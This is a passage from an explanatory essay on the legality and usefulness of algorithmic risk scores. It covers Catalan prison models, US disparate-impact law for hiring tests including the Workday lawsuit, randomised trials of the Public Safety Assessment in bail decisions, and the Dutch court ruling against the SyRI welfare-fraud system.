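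The choice of model matters for about 30% of the test group, roughly 570 people, because at least one model disagreed with the others about them. If two random models agree 91% of the time overall and always agree about the other 70% of the group, they agree about these people only around 70% of the time (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91). Most of these people had scores close to the threshold.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. The published error rates can be turned into approximate numbers of people:

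| Method | Wrongly flagged, of about 1,336 who did not return | Missed, of about 545 who returned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 69 | 460 | 71.5% |
| A typical single new model | 574 | 93 | 64.6% |
| Lowest score of the 78 | 371 | 170 | 71.2% |

RisCanvi classifies 71.5% of people correctly, but predicting that nobody would return would have been correct for about 71%. RisCanvi misses 84% of the people who do return. Compared with the average of the ten starting models, the lowest-score rule falsely flags about 200 fewer people and misses about 80 more who return.

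The rule is lenient only compared with the other new models. It wrongly flags more than five times as many people as RisCanvi does now, so a prisoner who would not reoffend is better off under RisCanvi. Part of the rule's advantage over a single model comes from the training data. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the researchers could include only people who had already returned to prison, because five years had not yet passed for the rest. This probably made the models predict too many returns, and taking the lowest score corrects for some of that.

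The researchers studied one prison system and one simple kind of model, and their requirements on progress and fairness may have made the models more alike. Earlier work, some of it on the COMPAS data, often found much more disagreement between models. The 78 models are only a sample of the equally good ones, so a person who gets the same result from all of them might get a different result from a model the search missed.

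Canada's duty of accuracy does little to help a prisoner when equally accurate models disagree about that prisoner's risk. If the prison service had 78 validated tools with the same error rate, using any one of them could satisfy section 24(1), even if half rated the prisoner high-risk and half did not. The service could at least tell the warden that the tools disagreed.

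## Hiring: when validation is a legal defence

Canada's prison service must take reasonable steps to keep its risk scores accurate, whether or not they disadvantage a particular group. American employers have no such general duty and may hire with a test that predicts nothing. But if the test rejects one group much more often than another, the employer may have to prove in court that the test works.

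Validation can be a defence under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the same law under which women in Los Angeles won their pension case. Their employer had explicitly charged women more than men, so accurate statistics were no defence. Most hiring tests don't use sex or race, but if one still has a disparate impact, accurate prediction can make it lawful. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that workers must be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule excludes more women than men, so an employer may use it only if the job requires lifting that much.

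### Griggs and Albemarle

The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, ran a plant in North Carolina where Black employees had worked only in the lowest-paid department. On the day in 1965 when Title VII took effect, the company began to require two written tests for jobs in the better departments, in addition to a high-school diploma. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. White employees without a diploma who had joined before these rules were still doing the same jobs well.

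The lower courts believed that the company had not meant to discriminate. Justice Department lawyers who now want to narrow the doctrine concede, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that there was "at least a serious risk" of intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled against the company regardless of its motives, because neither requirement was significantly related to how well people did the work.

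Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the justices examined a paper mill's evidence that its tests predicted job performance. Shortly before the trial, the mill had hired a psychologist, who compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The scores matched the rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others. The Court found the study inadequate. The supervisors had no clear standard to judge by. Most of the jobs studied were near the top of the ladder, although the mill used the tests to fill jobs at the bottom. The employees in the study were experienced and mostly white, while many applicants were young, inexperienced and not white.

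A statistician would have raised the same objections, since the mill measured the outcome poorly and tested the wrong population. Nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's offenders either, but the judge could still consider the score. In *Albemarle*, the gap in the evidence counted against the party that used the test.

### The three steps

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case that reaches trial now goes through three steps:

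1. The applicant shows that a particular hiring practice causes a gap between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller gap.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women pass. The women's pass rate divided by the men's is 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. At least 40 women would have had to pass to satisfy the rule.

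The rule is a rough guide for enforcement, and the Guidelines make allowances for small numbers. If five of ten men and three of ten women pass, the ratio is again 0.6, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 65% of the time. With 100 men and 100 women passing at the same rates, it would arise less than 1% of the time. The ratio is another fairness measure that can conflict with those in the COMPAS dispute.

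The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width. If the employer lowers the pass mark until 90% of the men pass, about 78% of the women pass and the ratio rises to 0.86. If the employer raises the mark until only 10% of the men pass, about 3.5% of the women pass and the ratio falls to about 0.35. A company that receives hundreds of applications for each job and interviews only the top few is therefore much more likely to break the rule than a less popular one that uses the same test.

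With a ratio of 0.6, the employer must justify the test. The Guidelines allow an employer to validate a test by showing that scores predict job performance, that the test is a representative sample of the work, or that it measures a trait that matters for the job. If the employer relies on prediction, the correlation between scores and performance should generally be statistically significant. No minimum correlation applies to all jobs, but a larger gap between groups calls for a stronger correlation.

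Suppose the employer hired all 200 people for a trial season without looking at their scores. Of the 80 who had passed the test, 60 did the job well (75%). Of the 120 who had failed it, 48 did (40%). The correlation between passing the test and doing the job well is about 0.34, and a judge would probably accept that as proof that the test is job-related. The 48 good workers who had failed the test would then have no claim, unless someone could propose a better test.

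Now one of the rejected women proposes an alternative test, perhaps an hour of the actual work. When the same 200 people take it, 42 men and 38 women pass, and 60 of those 80 turn out to be good workers, as many as the old test found. The women's pass rate is 0.90 times the men's. If the new test costs no more and the employer refuses to use it, the employer loses despite its validation study. The employer could not have closed the gap by setting women a lower pass mark, because the 1991 law forbids different cut-offs by race or sex.

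But suppose the new test had found 58 good workers instead of 60. In a group of 80, a difference of two could easily be due to chance, so nobody can tell from these data whether the tests are equally effective. The applicant has to prove that they are, so the outcome depends on how much doubt the judge will tolerate.

Algorithms should make alternatives easier to find. Singh and Castillo's 78 models for Catalan prisons had similar error rates but made different predictions for some people. A developer could search a similar set of hiring models for the one with the smallest gap between groups.

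### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that accepted applications only through Workday's personnel software. All of them rejected him, one within 55 minutes (Dobson, 2026, *Even if discrimination isn't intentional, employers can still be on the hook*). Mobley is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression. He complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII against private employers, in 2021 and sued Workday in 2023.

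Mobley sued Workday rather than the companies that had rejected him, so he had to explain why employment law covered their supplier. He argued that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer, or an agent to which the companies had delegated hiring. The EEOC supported all three theories in a brief to the court. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment-agency theory but allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was an agent.

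In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Her latest ruling on the claims themselves, on 22 June 2026, let most of the recent additions to the lawsuit proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure for adding it.

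One surviving claim is that the software can screen out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps. Illness can cause such a gap, but so can childcare or a prison sentence. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless they are job-related and necessary for the business. If the plaintiffs prove that the software penalises gaps and so screens out disabled people, its ability to predict performance will become part of the defence. A gap might well predict that a person will leave sooner, and the court would then have to decide whether that is enough to meet the job-related and necessary standard.

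Workday says the allegations are false. It says its technology uses only qualifications, not race, age or disability, and does not make hiring decisions. It also says it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Using only qualifications does not rule out the use of proxies, since an employment history is a qualification that can also reveal an illness.

In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify their other claims as class actions. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each employer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000 people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings.

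Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence, because most job applications anywhere end that way. It would be better to compare the gap between older and younger applicants' success rates at the two sets of employers. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and Workday says the data the two sides exchanged contain no ages. Without ages, nobody can calculate a ratio like the 0.6 above.

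Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates or whether it predicts who will do a job well.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority. In it he argued that the doctrine "all but requires" employers to engage in racial balancing (quoted in Knappenberger, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, 2026). The EEOC lacked a quorum for much of 2025 because Trump had removed two of its Democratic members (Today's General Counsel, *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*). Once the agency had a Republican majority, its chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's version of the doctrine was constitutional.

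The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on such questions, answered on 9 June 2026 that it was not. The office reinterpreted each step of a disparate-impact claim, though it did not call for an end to such claims. Under its reading, the applicant must identify one specific practice and prove that it alone caused the gap. The employer then needs to show only that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumed job-related, and an employer can lose only if a practice has "no plausible job-relatedness". Finally, an alternative must serve the employer just as well at no greater cost, and the applicant loses if that is reasonably debatable.

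In the example, this would make the trial season unnecessary. The employer would only have to show that someone could sensibly expect people who pass to do better work than people who fail, not that they actually do. The woman whose alternative found 58 good workers would almost certainly lose.

The office also declared the Guidelines' validation rules unlawful, but it could not repeal them. The EEOC has put their repeal on its agenda, which the law firm Ogletree describes as a statement of intent, not a change in the law. By October the commission had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The description fits the 1978 Guidelines, which remain formally in force while the proposal is under review.

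Other changes have already taken effect. The EEOC repealed its guidelines on affirmative action in July, and in October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The Education Department dropped the disparate impact doctrine for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing disparate impact cases.

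### Who can still enforce it

The June opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a statute or a judgment, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Title VII still contains the three steps, and rejected applicants can still sue under it. Judges may find the office's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

Age claims, including the largest group in the Workday case, have a separate legal basis. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims for age in 2005, and the office did not challenge them because the Constitution gives age less protection than race or sex. Employers can also defeat age claims more easily, because they have to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age and need not have chosen the alternative with the smallest gap.

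State law matters more now that federal agencies have withdrawn. California has its own ban on disparate impact, and since October 2025 its regulations have made an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in cases about automated hiring. In her June ruling, Lin rejected Workday's argument that California law doesn't protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. She held that the law could apply because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. If that holding survives on appeal, California law could protect applicants to Workday's customers across the country.

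A Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The law presumably stops employers from blaming the software but still lets them prove that it predicts well.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the selection ratios by sex and race. It sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool predicts performance. The city can fine violators up to $1,500 a day, but state auditors criticised how it enforces the law in December 2025.

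The legal value of a validation study therefore depends on who brings the case. The table covers a hypothetical automated test with a ratio of 0.6 between the groups.

| Who enforces | Employer has a sound validation study | Employer has no study |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC, following the June opinion | Almost certainly no case | No case if the test is plausibly job-related |
| Applicant suing under Title VII | Employer wins unless the applicant proves a better alternative | Employer probably loses without other proof that the test fits the job |
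| Applicant with an age claim | Employer very likely wins | Employer may win if relying on the test was reasonable |
| New York City | Employer must publish the ratio | Employer must publish the ratio |

An employer who reads only the first row might stop paying for validation. That would be risky, because a private lawsuit may reach trial years later, under a different administration. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises them to continue as before.

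### The dispute over the doctrine

The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection is that disparate-impact doctrine pushes employers to discriminate. An employer with a gap in hiring rates between groups can prove that its test is valid, or it can adjust its hiring until the gap disappears. Proving validity is expensive, since the Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that links scores to performance, and one popular handbook on them runs to 192 pages. Hiring by race may be cheaper, and the Constitution forbids the government to pressure anyone into it. Nearly every employer is exposed to claims, because nearly every hiring requirement has a disparate effect on some group.

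The office's example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city threw out the results, partly for fear of a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that throwing them out was illegal discrimination, because the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose such a claim. Justice Scalia, in a separate opinion, predicted that disparate-impact doctrine would eventually conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

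A group of former EEOC leaders published a reply on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's summary, they argue that Title VII was never limited to intentional discrimination, since its original text also covers practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. No other justice joined Scalia's opinion, and the majority in the New Haven case had already explained how the two parts of the statute fit together. The former officials also say that the Justice Department cites no evidence that employers balance their hiring by race. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson likewise argue that the office misdescribes how the standard of proof works, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

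The worry that liability pushes employers towards quotas is reasonable, but it depends on how much it costs to prove that a test is valid. An employer that can prove this has no reason to hire by race, because the test's validity is its defence. The pressure falls on employers that can't afford a validation study or whose tests don't work, and only the first group deserves much sympathy. A simpler standard of validation would help that group. Presuming that tests are job-related would help both groups equally, and it would remove the main legal reason to find out which tests work.

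Such a reason matters more for software than it did for Duke Power's written tests. The office would keep the doctrine as a way to detect hidden intent, but a model trained on past hiring decisions can reproduce a bias that nobody at the company intends or knows about. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) that employers should ask of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" An employer can answer that without knowing how a model reaches its scores, as long as it has records of how its hires performed.

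The office's own position creates a legal problem for a developer with many equally accurate models. It accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial gap can be a sign of discrimination. It also maintains that a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. So one applicant could sue a company for keeping its old model, and another could sue it for switching to the one with the smaller gap.

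## The Public Safety Assessment: does a valid score improve decisions?

An American employer can defend a hiring test in court by showing that it predicts job performance. Judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial often have a validated predictor too, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Researchers have also tested its effect by giving the score to judges in some cases, withholding it in others, and comparing the results.

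The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American philanthropy, introduced the PSA in 2013 after looking for predictors in more than 1.5 million cases. *Judging from Empirical Research* (The Practice, 2017) lists the nine it kept: age at arrest, whether the charge is violent, whether other charges were pending, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, court dates missed in the past two years, court dates missed before that, and any prior sentence to jail or prison. The developers left out anything that staff could learn only from an interview, such as whether the defendant has a job.

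Staff add up points to get a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. The points are the same everywhere, but each county writes its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation, such as release without bail. Those rules reflect local resources and how much risk officials will tolerate, so the recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore, already includes a choice of threshold.

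Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions about such a tool: whether it predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they see it. A tool can outperform judges without changing their decisions, for example if they disregard it.

### How well the score predicts

The PSA and COMPAS were among the pretrial tools with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73. Suppose that a court releases 1,000 people, police rearrest 250 of them, and the scores of those rearrested and those not rearrested follow bell curves of the same width. With an AUC of 0.65, the 200 people with the highest scores would include about 81 of the 250. Their rearrest rate would be about 40%, compared with 21% for everyone else. That is useful information, but a judge who jailed all 200 would detain about 119 people who would not have been rearrested and still miss two-thirds of the 250.

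Researchers have tested the PSA on local defendants in several places. *Public safety assessment* (DeMichele et al., 2020) analyzed 164,597 cases in Kentucky and found that the PSA's predictive performance was in line with what the field generally accepts, although the link between the missed-court score and missed court dates differed by race. In Pennington County, South Dakota, the research firm Policy Research tested the scores for missed court dates and new arrests on 4,570 cases and compared their performance across demographic groups. New Mexico, which began using the PSA in one county in 2017, completed a statewide validation in December 2025.

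Across 11 studies of pretrial tools, predictive performance was broadly similar for different racial groups, though three studies found it lower for defendants of colour. Most of this research tests whether people with the same score have the same outcomes regardless of race, which is the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. It seldom reports false positive rates.

### Comparing an algorithm with judges

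The best-known evidence that an algorithm could outperform judges comes from New York. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past bail cases and simulated its decisions. The algorithm could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

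Such comparisons are hard because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if free. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge releases 60, of whom 12 (20%) miss court. The judge may have jailed the other 40 for a reason that the records leave out, and 40% of them might have missed court if released. An algorithm that released them based on their records would then do worse than in a test that assumed a 20% rate for them too.

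Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges in courts that assigned cases at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. Since the two judges see similar people, researchers can let the algorithm choose 20 of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to jail, then compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. They know how all 90 behaved because all 90 were released. For defendants whom even lenient judges jailed, the researchers tested a range of assumptions about how these defendants would have behaved if released.

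Lenders have the same gap in their data, since they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the two kinds of mistake hurt different people. Lending records show bad loans, which hurt the lender, but not wrongful refusals, which hurt the applicant. Similarly, in bail decisions, a crime by a released defendant is visible but a needless detention isn't.

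Judges may also care about something other than the predicted outcome. A judge might release a risky defendant who has small children, or jail someone who would come to court but has threatened a victim. A test based on missed court dates counts both decisions as errors. New York suits this kind of study because judges there are legally required to weigh flight risk and not dangerousness. The simulation also still showed gains when the researchers allowed for judges who prefer to keep employed or married defendants free.

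The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and jailing low-risk people accused of something serious. Strict judges jailed extra people from the whole range of risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants. Even a model trained to imitate the judges outperformed them, presumably because it copied their habits without their inconsistency. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later analysis of the same data in which at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction errors. Replacing judges with an algorithm only where they made such errors was a clear improvement, but whether to replace them in every case depended on how one weighed the harms.

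None of this tests the PSA, which is much simpler than the algorithm in the simulation. The simulation also assumes that the court always follows the algorithm, and New York's law has changed since. Under a reform that took effect in 2020, judges in New York City could legally set bail in only 34% of their cases in 2024, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice (2026). Across the state, the share of nonviolent felony cases in which judges set bail or jailed the defendant without it fell from 50% in 2019 to 26% in 2024. The legislature achieved this decline by restricting judges' power, without improving predictions.

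### The trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges. In even-numbered cases, staff gave the PSA report to the court commissioner, the judicial officer who ran the first hearing, while in odd-numbered cases the software withheld it. The commissioner then chose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released.

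Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data and counted how often the commissioner followed the score.

| | Commissioner did not see the score | Commissioner saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score favoured a signature bond, and the commissioner gave one | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
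| Score favoured cash bail, and the commissioner set it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Agreement overall | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |

Seeing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The share of defendants given cash bail hardly differed between the two groups, at about a quarter in each.

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if a defendant gets a signature bond and then misbehaves, or gets cash bail but would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but randomisation makes it possible to measure how its frequency differs between groups. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, of whom 750 would behave on a signature bond. If 560 of those 750 get one in the first group and 565 in the second, then 190 face needless bail in the first group and 185 in the second. The researchers can count the 560 and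 the 565 but not the 750. Because random assignment makes that unknown total about the same in both groups, five more people behaving on a signature bond means about five fewer facing needless bail.

On this measure, the score made no detectable difference. The commissioner's error rate was about the same with and without it, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a violent crime. This was also true for white and non-white defendants, and for men and women.

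Following the score automatically would have been worse. It would have meant cash bail for 36% of defendants, and many of the additional people would have behaved without it. For violent crime, the score's overall error rate was clearly higher than the commissioner's. Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied how bad a needless bail is relative to a missed offence, from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad, and the score alone was never clearly better.

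They warn that interim data can only illustrate their method, but the final results agree with the interim ones. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. They found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either.

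Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate risky from safe defendants well in Dane County, where people who scored high for risk of missing court missed it only slightly more often than people who scored low. The other is that bail hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. Since the rest would have behaved the same either way, better predictions could have helped with very few defendants.

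### Whom would bail change?

If bail changes the behavior of only a few defendants, a judge needs to know who they are, and a risk score can't identify them. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) divide defendants into four groups by what they would do under each decision.

| Group | If released without bail | If given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
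| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

A risk score estimates the chance of a new arrest without bail, so it doesn't distinguish people whose new arrest bail would prevent from people who would be arrested again either way. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% risk, and bail would reduce the first one's risk to 10% but leave the second one's unchanged. They get the same score, although there is a reason to set bail only for the first.

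The difference changes the decision rule. In the version of the threshold formula that measures costs in crimes prevented, detaining a person with risk p gains p − c, where c is the cost of the detention. That assumes detention removes the whole risk. If r₀ is the risk without the intervention and r₁ the risk with it, the gain is

(r₀ − r₁) − c

With c at 0.1, bail yields a gain of 0.1 for the first defendant and a loss of 0.1 for the second. Averaged over many people, r₀ − r₁ is the preventable share minus the backlash share. The hopeless group adds equally to r₀ and r₁, so its size does not affect the difference.

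No one can tell which group a particular defendant belongs to, because each person gets only one decision. Imai and colleagues show how to compare ways of deciding once somebody has put values on the outcomes, including regret over needless bail, but they have not built a working triage score. Their method requires knowing what the judges knew, and they tried it on a trial where that was nearly possible. In four Utah counties, judges made the first decision from a file, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files for 9,855 cases.

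Utah's judges were much harsher than the score. The PSA recommended something stricter than plain release for about 35% of defendants, almost the same share as in Dane County, but the judges set cash bail for about 82% when they didn't see the score and 76% when they did. Based on the published percentages, the police arrested or cited about 16% of defendants again within two years when judges didn't see the score and 17% when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the same tool would have made decisions harsher in Wisconsin and more lenient in Utah, mainly because the judges' decisions without the score were so different.

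Whether the Utah judges made better decisions with the score depends on how one weighs the possible outcomes. The score made the judges more lenient, so the case for showing it to them is stronger the more harm one thinks bail itself does. Under some weightings, the best decision rule would set bail far less often than the judges did.

### Replies to the trial results

Defenders of risk scores can say that the Dane County trial tested a tool that the commissioner mostly didn't use. A score that changes one decision in 18 can have little effect, however accurate it is. Shang (2025) reports in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* that New York City's judges don't follow their assessment tool's recommendations either, and that they depart from them unevenly by race.

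The design of the trial may have made this worse. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that people like to decide consistently. A commissioner who sees a score in only half the cases might largely ignore it, or pick up its logic and apply it to the other half. Either response would make the two groups look alike. Dane County began printing the score for every eligible defendant in January 2020, according to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, but that left no comparison group.

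Evidence from elsewhere on full use of risk scores is not encouraging. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a Texas county that introduced a risk score overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect lasted no more than two months. Following the score more closely would not necessarily help, since in Dane County it would have meant more unnecessary bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm by overriding it. Those judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which barely predicts misconduct.

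Another reply is that the trial was too small. It had a good chance of detecting only large effects, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it reasonably powered. With about 945 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference in new crime of up to four percentage points either way. If every decision the score changed was a switch from release to bail, and 5% of those people behaved better as a result, new crime would fall by about 0.3 of a percentage point. A trial would need more than 300,000 cases in each group to detect that reliably. The trial therefore can't rule out a small benefit. But if the likely benefit is three fewer incidents per 1,000 cases, a bigger trial would do little to help the score's defenders.

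Counties that adopted the PSA have also reported good results. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county changed other policies at the same time, so the score may explain little of the improvement. Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the PSA, published a success story about Lucas County, Ohio, but the article now carries a note that the research behind it could not be reproduced.

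### What this means for permissibility

None of these findings makes the PSA unlawful. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS at sentencing, it did not consider whether seeing the score improved judges' decisions. Judges are allowed to read many documents that turn out not to help. In Dane County, Danser and colleagues found no harm from the score.

The findings matter more for the bail decision that a judge uses the score to justify. A defendant awaiting trial is legally innocent, so the usual justification for bail or jail is that it will prevent harm or bring the defendant back to court. New York judges may impose only the control "necessary to reduce flight risk and assure return to court", in the words of a report quoted in Davis Vanguard's *New York Bail Reform Reduces Recidivism, Study Finds* (2025). Bail is hard to call necessary if it would not change whether a particular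 defendant comes back, even if the risk of flight is high and the score measures it perfectly.

Showing the commissioner the score did leave some defendants in Dane County worse off. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 58% got a signature bond when the commissioner did not see the score and 45% when the commissioner did. For every 100 such people, 13 more had to find money, most of them $500 or less, yet the trial as a whole found no reduction in crime. The score's validity does not show that those payments achieved anything. The average harm was nil because defendants with lower scores tended to benefit, but that is a poor reason to burden those with higher scores.

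This argument is weaker against detention. A person in jail can't miss court or commit a crime on the street, so r₁ is close to zero during detention and the risk score measures approximately how much detention reduces risk. The case for detention then depends mostly on its cost, c, which Stevenson and Mayson's survey respondents set very high.

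## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands: SyRI and Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2020, a Dutch court ended the government's use of SyRI, a tool for flagging possible welfare fraud, by striking down its legal basis. The court did not decide how well SyRI predicted fraud. Amsterdam was by then building its own tool, Smart Check. The city took far more care over bias and openness than the government had with SyRI, but it abandoned Smart Check in 2023 after a trial on real applications.

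### How SyRI worked

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) linked separate authorities' records to find people who might be breaking the rules on benefits, taxes or employment. Under a law in force from 2014, a group of authorities, such as a city, the tax office and a benefits agency, could ask the minister of social affairs to run a project. They could supply 17 categories of data, including a person's work, taxes, housing, debts, pension and past penalties.

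A foundation that handles data for Dutch municipalities replaced the names with codes, merged the files and compared them with a risk model. The state told the court that each warning sign earned points, with more points for rarer signs, and that only people above a fixed cut-off counted as potential hits. One sign might be that someone claimed welfare as a single person but a healthcare allowance as a married one. The foundation then restored the names of the people above the cut-off, and analysts at the ministry's inspectorate decided which of them were worth investigating. The analysts issued a risk report on each of these people, which could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

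### The judgment of February 2020

Several civil-rights groups sued, and a trade union confederation joined them. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court applied Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it, the aim is legitimate and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition requires a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion.

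The judges accepted SyRI's aim of fighting fraud. They also accepted the state's figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and agreed that the government should use new technology against it. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls this part of the ruling somewhat disappointing. The claimants had argued that SyRI could hardly be necessary because its projects had caught almost nobody. The judges held that European case law does not require a state to prove beforehand that such a tool works.

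The judges found it hard to think of any personal data that SyRI's 17 categories left out. They held that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even if no penalty follows, because several authorities could use it without the person knowing it exists.

The judges needed to know what SyRI did before they could decide whether its benefit justified this intrusion. The state said that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but it kept the model and its warning signs secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to them. The judges concluded that they could not check this description or the state's claim that inspectors had validated the model. They also could not rule out that the model linked fraud to poverty or a migrant background, a risk they took seriously because the government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem neighbourhoods.

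There was also no independent body that reviewed a project before it began. Each authority decided whether its own data were necessary, and nobody assessed the combined files. A national steering group advised the minister, but its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. Taking all this together, the judges ruled that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect.

The judges never found that SyRI flagged the wrong people. A secret study proving that it was extremely accurate would not have changed their ruling, because they could not have relied on evidence they were unable to check. Evidence of accuracy was still relevant to the balance they had to strike, since one of their complaints was that they could not see the objective criteria behind the warning signs.

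A tool of this kind could still be lawful under the ruling. The judges wrote that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8, and they distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which authorities had exchanged a limited set of data. They refused to order the state to publish its models and suggested that other legal safeguards might make up for the secrecy. A government might therefore be able to keep a model secret if an independent body could examine it, much as a New York court let an expert study the data behind COMPAS in confidence.

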